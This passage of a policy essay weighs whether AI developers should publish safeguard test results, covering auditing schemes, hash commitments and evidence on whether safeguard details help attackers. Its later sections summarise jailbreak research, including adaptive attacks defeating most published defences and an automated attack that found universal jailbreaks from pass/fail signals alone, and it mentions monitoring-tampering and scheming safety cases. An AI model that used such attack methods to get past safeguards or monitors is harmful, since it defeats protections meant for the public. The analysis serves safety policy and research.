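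Silence is even weaker evidence of bad results when companies can have a legitimate reason for secrecy. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, explained that managers disclose selectively because some disclosures harm the firm. With safeguards, disclosure could harm the public. Suppose that 60 of 100 companies have good test results and 40 have bad ones, and that the companies with bad results all stay silent. If every company with good results publishes, silence proves that the results are bad. But if publishing would help attackers in half of the good cases, 30 companies with good results stay silent too. A silent company then has a 43% chance of having good results (30 out of 70). If publishing would help attackers in all 60 good cases, every company would stay silent, and readers would have no reason to change their initial estimate of 60%.

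Charnock, Moreno and colleagues describe two reasons developers are reluctant to publish stress tests of the safeguards on models they use internally. The results might expose a vulnerability, or they might show that the safeguards are inadequate. Outsiders can't tell which reason is behind a company's decision not to publish, so the security excuse is most useful to companies that are hiding inadequate safeguards.

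But the need to protect the public from attackers explains a company's silence only about facts that would help them. If a company gives that reason and then withholds the number of hours its testers spent, which would be of little use to an attacker, readers have good reason to become more suspicious. They shouldn't draw Grossman's full conclusion, because the company may not have the figure or may not have thought to include it. The company could remove much of the doubt by explaining why the figure is missing.

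Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts the seller has. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Readers can reasonably treat a short summary full of good news the same way. But that would be too harsh on the ChatGPT agent card. OpenAI said it was sharing "select results" but included seven universal attacks, so it clearly hadn't chosen only the flattering ones.

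A company may also keep quiet because it can't predict how people will react. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses this exception, in which the speaker is uncertain what the audience wants. Readers could take a finding of seven universal attacks as evidence of thorough testing or of weak safeguards, so a cautious communications department might prefer not to publish it.

In practice, people are also less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran experiments in which one player could choose whether to disclose private information to another. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many recipients weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of safeguard reports get very little feedback, because the disasters the safeguards are meant to prevent are rare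 and companies don't have to announce every near miss. A company with bad results may therefore lose little by withholding them. This is a good reason to require companies to disclose their results, at least the facts that aren't dangerous.

### Cotra's argument for evidence transparency

In September 2026, many people in the industry were discussing how outside groups could verify companies' safety commitments. Cotra argued that this discussion was premature for loss-of-control risk, the danger that AI systems escape human control. In her view, companies' claims about this risk are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and there are no settled ways to measure it. She thinks it is more urgent for companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence.

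She wants investigators to aim for *evidence transparency*, which means publishing as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Readers could then reach their own view on difficult scientific questions without relying on the investigators' judgement, though they would still have to trust the investigators not to lie about what they found.

Cotra expects three benefits. One is that companies could learn from one another in enough detail to try each other's methods on their own systems. She says researchers at AI companies already study rivals' system cards and risk reports for practical ideas, but usually find too little detail. Companies could in theory share the evidence privately, but she says people have tried this and found it very difficult, partly for legal reasons.

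Scientists outside the companies could also help set standards. They would bring new ideas and different incentives, since a catastrophe would harm them but they gain much less than company employees do from moving fast. Cotra thinks standards written with their help would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed.

*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's work on a risk report covering several AI companies. METR had to justify in advance each piece of information it wanted to publish, and the companies could redact whatever they wanted. For months, only a very small group inside METR could see and discuss everything. When the group could finally talk to more of its peers, those peers raised many new considerations. Cotra doesn't say whether any of these changed METR's conclusions, but the episode suggests that even experts with unusually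 good access miss things when few people can check their thinking.

Finally, publishing the evidence would let outsiders judge the evaluators. If an evaluator visits a company and publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell a careful investigation from a friendly one, and companies have a reason to choose friendly evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly warns that announcing only that a review took place could create a false sense of security if people took it as proof that the company's practices were adequate. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while people still questioned the field's science and independence. Publishing the evidence would let the public judge whether evaluators and other trusted readers deserve that trust, which is the best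 argument against showing it only to them.

### How well the argument fits misuse

Misuse safeguards have human adversaries who can read whatever a company publishes. This weakens Cotra's argument most where she wants companies to copy each other's methods. A rival needs a lot of detail to reproduce a classifier, and an attacker could use much of the same detail to build a copy and practice attacks on it.

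On the other hand, the public has more to gain when misuse safeguards spread. An attacker can choose whichever capable model has the weakest protections, so one company's excellent filters do limited good if a competitor's model answers the same question. Companies could share sensitive designs privately and publish the rest, though Cotra's account suggests private sharing is harder than it sounds.

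Her case for including outside scientists applies better here. Much of the relevant expertise lies outside AI companies, among virologists, chemists and security researchers. The science of misuse safeguards is also somewhat more mature than the science of loss of control, since testers can at least measure how long a jailbreak takes. But *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or to compare them between models. It recommends making results comparable across companies, unlike the red-teaming results that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025.

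The argument for letting readers judge the evaluators applies here almost unchanged. For example, OpenAI's account of how the UK AI Security Institute tested ChatGPT agent let readers see the testers' advantages over a real attacker and the company's influence on the questions. Neither fact seems likely to help someone build a weapon.

### What AI Lab Watch found in the companies' claims

In August 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman assessed four companies' misuse safeguards in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on his blog AI Lab Watch. He judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that their safeguards were fairly robust, but not a complete and valid safety case. He wrote that Google DeepMind had given almost no information and hadn't even specified that it used classifiers to block dangerous answers.

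He was more doubtful about xAI's claims for Grok 4 because the model did not refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent. He allowed that this might be intentional, and that the safeguards might be narrow but effective. If xAI had published which kinds of requests it meant to block, readers would know whether the safeguards had failed or were never meant to block these requests.

These judgements are about what the companies showed, and a company that shows little may still have good safeguards. Stein-Perlman thinks companies largely know how to prevent misuse, and he considers stolen models and models with harmful goals of their own much bigger problems. That makes his criticism more credible, since he had no need to exaggerate the danger of misuse.

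One of his doubts was well placed. He wrote that some companies' safeguards seemed adequate when switched on, but that it was unclear whether they were always on. At the time, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were missing from its contractor platforms. He didn't identify those platforms, and couldn't have from public documents, but he had noticed that the companies gave much less evidence about where the classifiers ran than about how well they worked.

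Stein-Perlman also objects to standards that nobody could fail. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he complains that this could describe the right standard for any level of danger, because it doesn't specify how sure the company has to be. He notes that an earlier version of the policy promised independent audits of OpenAI's evaluations and safeguards, but says OpenAI ignored that promise. The current wording lets OpenAI decide whether outside testing is warranted, which he calls weaker but more honest.

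Companies with similarly high transparency scores can publish very different amounts of evidence, because some scores measure what companies promise to disclose. When Stelling and colleagues graded companies' safety policies on public disclosure, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft shared the top score of 75%. But xAI published far less about how its safeguards performed than Anthropic or OpenAI did.

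In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman wishes that companies would explain how they interpret their test results and what would change their minds, which he says "should be easy". OpenAI already records something similar in its internal risk assessments and would mainly need to decide to publish it.

### Whether most of the hidden evidence is dangerous

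The main objection to publishing is that some evidence would help attackers, and that a reader's right to check a claim doesn't outweigh the danger of giving someone a working jailbreak or a route to a weapon. Supporters of publication mostly accept this, but argue that companies also withhold a lot of evidence that would be safe to publish.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that drug companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols, data on harmful side effects and statistical analysis plans. It proposes that AI researchers likewise separate the evidence for a claim from the material that would give others a dangerous capability. They could show sensitive material to vetted researchers, or they could announce that it exists, explain why they are withholding it, and release it once the danger has passed.

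*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) draws on an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model couldn't secretly work against its developers. It similarly recommends that developers publish the structure, assumptions, limitations and thresholds of their safety arguments, along with at least part of the evidence. If they withhold anything, it says they should state that it exists and explain its role in the argument. In May 2025, Anthropic did roughly the first of these for its threat models, but not for the missing figures from its bug bounty.

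The public evidence that most withheld evidence is harmless is incomplete. Anthropic's missing bounty figures support the claim, as do the hours, thresholds and false-alarm rates that OpenAI left out for ChatGPT agent. Anthropic's researchers published similar bounty figures for older classifiers in January 2026, which also supports the claim, although they had a better system by then. When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, it cited competition rather than the risk of helping attackers.

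However, outsiders can list only the gaps they recognise. Anyone who knows that testers attacked a filter can easily notice that the number of hours they spent is missing, but if the company cleanly removes a dangerous detail, outsiders can't tell that it was there. Lists of known omissions will therefore contain a disproportionate number of harmless facts, so they can't show what share of all the withheld material is safe.

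The share may also matter less than it seems, because the most hazardous material can be what readers most need. Even if Anthropic had published everything except its threat models in 2025, outsiders couldn't have judged its conclusion.

Someone with both the confidential and public versions of a safeguard report could test the claim by sorting every passage removed from the public one by whether it would help an attacker, a competitor or neither. They could then publish the totals. No such count appears to be public. California's rules on redactions could supply some of the data, but they wouldn't cover results left out of summaries.

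## The case for confidential review with a published verdict

Someone with both the confidential and public versions of a safeguard report could see how much was cut, judge whether the full argument holds, and tell everyone else. People who take a middle position between secrecy and publication want a qualified outsider to read everything, keep the sensitive details private and publish a verdict. Financial auditors already work this way. Investors rarely see a company's contracts or bank records, but they can read the opinion of an auditor who has.

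Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case for this approach in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that publication alone isn't enough, because developers have good reason to withhold some of the evidence and much of it takes an expert to interpret. They want private auditors, whether businesses or nonprofits, to check developers' safety claims against non-public evidence. Governments would set minimum standards for the auditors and punish negligent ones, but wouldn't do most of the auditing, because they struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology.

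Illinois has moved in this direction. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that the state's SB 315 (2026) requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. However, an auditor could find that a company complied without deciding whether its safeguards are good enough.

### How much a verdict can establish

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four *AI Assurance Levels* by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

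| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor can use | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The model, with its safety classifiers on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between the documents and actual practice; other systems; anything the company hides |
| 2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; unredacted safety cases; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across the company | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment |
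| 3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

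In January 2026 they considered level 1 the best anyone had achieved. They recommended it as a minimum for all frontier developers, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

For safeguard reports, the step from level 1 to level 2 is especially valuable. A level 1 auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value. A level 2 auditor reruns some of the company's tests, looks for cherry-picked results and confirms that the tested model is the one customers use. These checks would help with a report like Anthropic's from May 2025, whose main red-teaming results came from different classifiers than the ones the company deployed.

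But even a level 2 auditor might have missed the contractor platforms where Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers weren't running. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-known system and misses a riskier one elsewhere. A level 2 auditor assumes the systems it samples are representative, so it would have found the gap only if its sample included those platforms. Readers of a verdict therefore need to know which systems the auditor left out, and Brundage and colleagues would require every audit report to list what it excluded and why.

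### Who picks and pays the reviewer

A company that picks its own reviewer may pick a lenient one, and a reviewer who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Paying the same fee whatever the verdict only partly solves this, because a critical reviewer could still lose the next contract.

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit and limit how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client. Other fields typically set this limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Such a limit may be impractical for frontier AI because there are so few developers. Even a firm with five equal clients would get 20% of its income from each.

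They would prefer that someone other than the developer pay for the review, such as insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry body that collects a levy. They don't recommend one of these because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. Insurers have a strong interest in measuring risk accurately, but this interest is limited for bioweapons because insurance policies have a maximum payout. An insurer loses no more from a catastrophe that kills millions than from a much smaller one that reaches the maximum. A levy or a public fund therefore looks like a better way to pay for reviews of misuse safeguards.

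### What the reviewer may see

A company that chooses the evidence can leave out unfavorable results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving evaluators the same access to the company's systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. It also recommends that the company grant requests for more information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it give the evaluator that reason. The paper focuses on risks from companies' own use of AI, but these terms would suit a review of misuse safeguards equally well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has committed the company to hosting evaluators on an ongoing basis, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised evaluators employee-like access.

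Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors can. This would stop a company from improving its verdict by withholding evidence.

Wide access makes leaks more likely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues list precautions from other industries, such as reading rooms on company premises and accounts that expire automatically. A company can also divide the most sensitive material among reviewers. For example, a biosecurity specialist could read the threat model while colleagues test the filters. The colleagues would then have to trust the specialist's view of which requests matter most.

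A reviewer testing a company's account monitoring needs to look like an ordinary customer. If the company recognises the tester's account, it might watch it more closely than usual, which would make the monitoring look better than it is. Testing the monitoring properly therefore means secretly breaking the company's terms of use, so Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for researchers who do it.

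### Who controls the published text

A right to redact lets a company remove sensitive details from a reviewer's report, but doesn't let it suppress the findings altogether, as a veto would. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* would give developers a narrow right to redact and leave editorial control with the evaluator. Amodei has proposed similar limits, under which a company could cut material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but couldn't cut a finding just because it was unfavourable.

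A company could call almost any evidence that a filter is weak "commercially sensitive", since it might drive customers away. Someone other than the company therefore has to settle disputes over what the term covers. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration until there is a standards body to do it.

A contract could also include an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings but requires it to disclose the purpose and dates of the review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* accepts that this might persuade nervous companies to take part, but ultimately calls for guarantees that they can't block publication. Using such a veto would at least be embarrassing, because readers would know that the blocked findings exist. That makes Grossman's argument for assuming the worst much stronger than when a company publishes nothing.

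The reviewer should also be free to say that the company cut material and whether the conclusion depends on it. Otherwise readers may think they have seen all the important evidence. Brundage and colleagues add that when a company publishes a summary of an audit, the auditor should attest that the summary is fair. Requiring the same for safeguard reports would help close SB 53's loophole for results left out of summaries, because an auditor who had seen the missing result could refuse to sign.

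### How often the reviewer reports

A yearly verdict on a filter that the company updates every few weeks would soon be out of date. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators work at the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company would then publish a response stating which recommendations it will adopt and why it rejects any others.

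Brundage and colleagues also propose that each verdict state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings. If any of these changed materially, the verdict would lapse or drop to a lower level of assurance. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as material.

Companies can prepare for regular visits, which is one reason to use surprise checks or a permanent presence. But reviewers who spend years alongside a company's staff may grow too sympathetic to them. Rotating reviewers reduces this risk but also removes people who know the company's systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that colleagues who work elsewhere could check the findings instead.

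### Making a withheld report easier to check later

Reviewers can be wrong, and someone may need to re-examine the full report years later, perhaps after an attack. A company can make this easier by keeping better records when it releases the model.

A company can start by giving different readers different versions of its safeguard report. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full audit reports to the board, senior executives and sometimes regulators. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and the public would get a standard summary. If safeguard reports were shared the same way, readers of the fuller versions could notice when the public one was misleading.

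A redaction log would list every cut and the reason for it. An invented example shows how it could work:

| Section | What is missing | Reason | Does the conclusion depend on it? | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Steps where a novice most needs help | Could help attackers | Yes | No date set |
| Red-teaming | Wording of two jailbreaks | Could help attackers | No | After the fix |
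| Filter design | Cost of running the classifier | Trade secret | No | In two years |
| Red-teaming | Hours that testers spent | Trade secret | Yes | No date set |

Readers could immediately see that the last cut is hard to justify, whereas a general note like Anthropic's in May 2025 would hide it among the others. Someone who had read both versions would still need to confirm that the log was complete.

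Companies could also publish the same figures for every model, so that readers would notice if one was missing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard measures of how far AI has taken over AI research. It suggests that companies share the sensitive ones only with auditors or governments, or that governments collect them in confidence and combine them into industry-wide totals. A similar list for misuse safeguards might include the hours testers spent, the number of universal jailbreaks they found, the time taken to fix them, the share of harmless requests blocked and the share of traffic the filters cover. If Anthropic had needed to calculate the last figure, someone might have noticed the unprotected contractor platforms earlier. But companies might work to improve the figures rather than the safeguards, for example by paying weak testers for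 many hours.

### Committing to a report without publishing it

A company can also prove later that it hasn't rewritten a report it kept secret. It does this with a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. The procedure would work as follows:

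1. The company saves the full report as a file and adds a long random string to it.
2. It calculates the hash and publishes it when it releases the model, in a place where an independent party records the date.
3. It keeps the file, including the random string, and publishes only a redacted version or summary.
4. Later, it gives the file to an inspector, such as a new reviewer or an expert appointed by a court.
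5. The inspector calculates the hash again and compares it with the published one. If they match, nobody has altered the file since the company published the hash.

This is a form of *cryptographic commitment*. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines a commitment by two properties: it reveals nothing about the content (hiding), and nobody can later pass off different content as the original (binding). The random string provides hiding. Without it, if the company published its entire report except for one filter's miss rate, given to one decimal place, anyone could find that rate by trying all 1,001 values from 0.0% to 100.0% until one produced the published hash. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) recommends much the same procedure, including the random string and an independent timestamp, for disputes over whose hidden watermark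 an AI model contains.

Anthropic already uses hashes for software vulnerabilities that its models discover. When it announced its Mythos Preview model, it published hashes of the details of many vulnerabilities and promised to reveal those details after the vulnerabilities were fixed. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it never removes a hash from its public ledger, even if it withdraws the finding, and anyone can check a published finding against its hash. In November, Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 entries. It cautioned that the commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed a hash. A safeguard report would therefore need an independent timestamp. No developer appears to have published a hash of a full safeguard report.

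*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that a matching hash shows a document existed in a particular form by a certain time and hasn't changed since, but not that the document is true or correct, or that anyone authorised it. A hash would stop a company from quietly adding a warning to its report after an attack, but it would match just as well if the report's test results were invented. A company could also write one confident report and one worried report, publish hashes of both without explaining what they were, and later produce whichever suited it. To prevent this, it could publish a single labelled hash for each model's final report, in a ledger whose entries are never removed.

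The hash is also useless if the company loses the file. SB 53's five-year retention rule makes that less likely, and the hash would let an investigator confirm that the copy the company kept is the original.

More ambitious tools would check a report's content without showing it to a person. Brundage and colleagues hope that *zero-knowledge proofs*, which prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, will eventually let companies prove some facts about their systems directly. These proofs still take too much computing power to be practical at scale, and they suit precise statements better than judgements such as whether a threat model is realistic. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes having an AI model inspect the material inside secure hardware and answer questions about it, but the answers can be only as good as the model's judgement.

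### Objections to relying on a reviewer

Professional review can fail badly, as the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard show. Brundage and colleagues use these scandals to illustrate what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI reviewers have another reason to be lenient, because developers take part voluntarily and can refuse them access next time.

Even modest pressure would make a verdict much less informative. In the earlier invented example, a favourable verdict raised confidence to 88% because experts passed only 20% of inadequate safeguards. If commercial pressure led them to pass 50%, confidence should rise only to 74% (57 of 77 favourable verdicts would be correct). That is higher than the 67% from the company's own summary, but readers who didn't know about the pressure would still believe the 88%. The best protection is probably a body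 that inspects the auditors and can take away their accreditation, as Brundage and colleagues propose. The United States set up such a body for financial auditors after Enron.

There are also very few qualified reviewers. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Strict rules on independence would reduce the number further, since many experts own shares in AI companies. Very few evaluators are likely to know enough about both biological weapons and AI filters to judge a whole safeguard report. Brundage and colleagues also found that third parties had done little to assess whether safeguards were sufficient for a clearly defined threat model, which is the main question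 for a reviewer of such a report. Training more people would help, but it takes time. Developers also sometimes give evaluators little time to do their work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Cotra raises the most basic objection, which is that the public still can't check the verdict. Trusting the reviewer is better than trusting the company if the reviewer has less to gain from a favourable answer, but a bad reviewer may be hard to spot. Financial auditors are embarrassed when a company passes its audit and then collapses, but a reviewer of bioweapon safeguards could be wrong for years without anyone noticing, because attacks are rare.

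Readers may also expect too much of a published verdict. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public thinks an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors have promised much less. They suggest having a second auditor with the same access repeat some audits, and measuring how often different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If two teams read the same full reports and often disagreed about whether the safeguards were adequate, the public would learn, without seeing any of the confidential text, not to put much weight on either team's verdict.

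## Whether safeguard details help attackers

Developers' strongest argument for secrecy is that the details of their safeguards could greatly help attackers. If those details were useless to attackers, companies could publish their full reports and nobody would need a trusted reviewer. Cryptographers have distrusted this kind of argument for secrecy since the nineteenth century, but their reasons apply only partly to AI.

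### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not require secrecy, and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. The modern version, *Kerckhoffs's principle*, is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A key is shorter and easier to replace than a design, so an army that relies on a secret design is in serious trouble once somebody captures a machine.

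Security researchers now use "security by obscurity" to criticize reliance on secrecy about how a system works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what AI developers could learn from this tradition of criticism. They concede that hiding the design of a well-built system may make it harder to attack, but they object to depending on secrecy because it gives people false confidence and tends to weaken systems over time. They also accept that the tradition doesn't require disclosing every detail.

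The principle is hard to apply to a classifier because a classifier has no key. An attacker who knows exactly how a modern cipher works still has to find a key among more possibilities than any computer could try. But a complete copy of a classifier contains everything that determines which requests get through, so an attacker who has one can look for gaps in private. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that a defence that falls to a cluster of ordinary AI chips running for 24 hours lacks the kind of strength that encryption has.

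Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a good goal for misuse safeguards, but it isn't evidence that any safeguard meets that goal. A company that says its filter would fail if people knew how it worked may be right, but it is also admitting that the filter is fragile.

### Whether attackers or defenders learn more

The legal scholar Peter Swire noticed that programmers and soldiers have opposite slogans. Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, reconciles them by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The answers give four cases:

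| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the information is already easy to get | Open source: publishing improves security |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: secrecy improves security | Information sharing: defenders need it, but so do attackers |

Secrecy works best against a first attack. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but later ones will walk around it. Attackers can often try a computer system repeatedly with little effort, so they soon discover defenses of this kind. A hidden camera is different because a trespasser can walk past it many times without learning that it is there.

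Attackers learn something from every request that a real-time classifier blocks. Account monitoring reveals less, because a user who gets banned knows that something gave them away but not which of their messages did it. Secrecy should therefore protect the rules for monitoring accounts much better than it protects the general design of a classifier.

Swire also found that disclosure helps defenders most when they are numerous, hard to contact privately and not under one command. An AI company running its own model is closer to an army, because it knows who maintains its filters and can order changes. Most defenders who would learn something new from its report work at other companies.

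Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, applied similar reasoning to AI research. A year earlier, OpenAI had delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and researchers who favoured openness had borrowed arguments from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe thought those arguments made sense for software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw without help.

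Disclosure looks much worse when the flaw is hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. That reason hardly applies to misuse safeguards on a hosted model, because the company can update the filter for every user at once.

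Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that people can use knowledge of a detector to evade it, which applies directly to safeguard details. In research on Grover, a model that writes fake news, the articles a detector had missed were harder for it to catch afterwards unless it trained on many new examples. Shevlane and Dafoe saw this as a reason not to make detectors freely available.

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the information but not to discover it themselves. The novices considered in most safeguard reports probably fall below that zone, since a description of a classifier's design is of little use to someone who can't build one. But a skilled hobbyist might use the description to develop a jailbreak and post it online, where a novice could copy it. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe treat sharing between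 attackers as a separate factor.

### Patching a bug and retraining a classifier

A company can fix some flaws permanently, and knowing about them afterwards doesn't help attackers. Anthropic's early classifier study describes one such flaw. A tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer as harmful.

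A weakness in the classifier itself is harder to remove. The classifier learns from examples which text to permit and which to block, but nobody can check it on every possible text because the number is practically unlimited. If an attacker finds dangerous text that the classifier permits, the company can train it on similar examples to correct the error. The classifier may still be wrong about other text, and attackers can start probing again the same day.

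This difference weakens the best recent argument against secrecy. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models hackers who choose between *open* systems, which are easy to examine, and *closed* ones, which are harder. Good hackers report the flaws they find, and bad hackers exploit them. Bad hackers usually have more to gain, so they are more willing to put in the effort to examine a closed system.

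Suppose examining a closed system costs $10,000, and finding a flaw is worth $5,000 to a good hacker and $50,000 to a bad one (invented figures). Only the bad hacker will examine it. Park and Park prove that with enough hackers, a good one is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in an open system than in a closed one. The required number is not unrealistically large. If an average of five hackers examine a system, the chance that nobody examines it is below 1%.

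The proof measures security by who finds a flaw first, because a good hacker's report should lead to a fix. With a classifier, the report leads to only a partial fix, and the search continues. Park and Park don't model what happens after someone finds a flaw. They mention that AI tools now find software flaws faster than people can repair them, and argue that this could discourage good hackers and so strengthen their result. But slow repairs also reduce what defenders gain from finding a flaw first.

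In Park and Park's model, good and bad hackers also have the same costs. But a developer can lower costs for good hackers alone by inviting them to a bug bounty or giving them confidential documents. Park and Park's idea of openness includes paying for reports and promising not to sue honest researchers, and a company can do both without publishing its safeguard report. Their result is therefore a strong argument against keeping testers away, but a much weaker one for publishing the full report.

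Even in ordinary software, publishing a flaw immediately can do harm. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure of flaws, compared with more limited disclosure, made attacks spread faster and further and increased the risk of a first attack. The closest equivalent for an AI company would be publishing a working jailbreak, which hardly anyone recommends. The study is weaker evidence about the effects of publishing how a defence works or how well it performed.

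### What government testers gained from inside information

The best evidence that safeguard details help attackers comes from Anthropic, which shared some with government testers. Its paper *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, before and after deployment. The classifiers guarded models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

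Anthropic gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, along with models that had different amounts of protection, including none. It also gave them safeguard reports, an explanation of how the safeguards fit together, a record of known weaknesses, and the content policy with specific forbidden requests. The testers could see the classifiers' scores for their attempts, whereas an ordinary user sees only whether a request gets through.

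The testers found several universal jailbreaks. One led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than patch a single weakness, so a good tester's report can sometimes help a developer block a whole class of attacks. Anthropic said the documents helped the testers concentrate on promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses", and that access to live scores sped up their work.

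This is good evidence that the whole package helps attackers, but Anthropic doesn't report how much faster the testers were or compare them with a group that had less information. The evidence also can't show which items in the package mattered. The testers were government specialists who worked with Anthropic for months, at times in daily contact. Live scores and an unprotected model, which a published safeguard report would not give the public, may have helped them far more than any document.

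An attacker who learns that a classifier blocks every request scoring above 0.7 can't do much with that cut-off unless they can also see or estimate the scores of their own requests.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues rank access to classifiers among the most damaging things to leak, but they think safeguard details also help honest evaluators find a company's blind spots and badly chosen thresholds. They base both conclusions on reasoning and earlier literature, and did not measure either effect.

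### How attack success changes with access

*STACK* (2025), a study by researchers at FAR.AI and the AI Security Institute, comes closer to measuring whether safeguard details help attackers. It tested attacks on a model protected by several layers of safeguards. The attacks succeeded 71% of the time when the researchers could query the target system while developing them, and 33% of the time when they had to use a substitute instead.

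Access therefore mattered a lot, but attackers without it still succeeded a third of the time. Any customer can query a commercial model, so the 71% figure better reflects an attack on a released product. Keeping the report secret wouldn't remove that access, although bans and usage limits might.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. Most had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero, but the researchers raised the rate above 90% for most of them by adapting their attacks to each defence and using a lot of computing power. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, and people succeeded in every scenario they tried.

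The researchers changed several things at once, so this result doesn't prove that knowledge of a defence makes it useless. They had more computing power and better methods than the original testers, as well as an attack plan for each defence. For some of the simplest defences, the attacks that worked were the same kind that worked on an unprotected model, so special knowledge probably added little.

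Their results also make a low miss rate less informative to readers. They criticise developers for testing defences on fixed collections of old jailbreaks, and cite a 2025 xAI document as an example. A filter can score almost perfectly on such a collection and still fail against someone trying to beat that particular filter.

Other evidence suggests that strong attackers don't need inside information. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the AI Security Institute reported that an automated attack produced universal jailbreaks for classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI while learning only whether each attempt got through. The attack took months to develop and hundreds of thousands of queries to run. The researchers attacked OpenAI's classifier from accounts exempt from bans, and they note that repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned.

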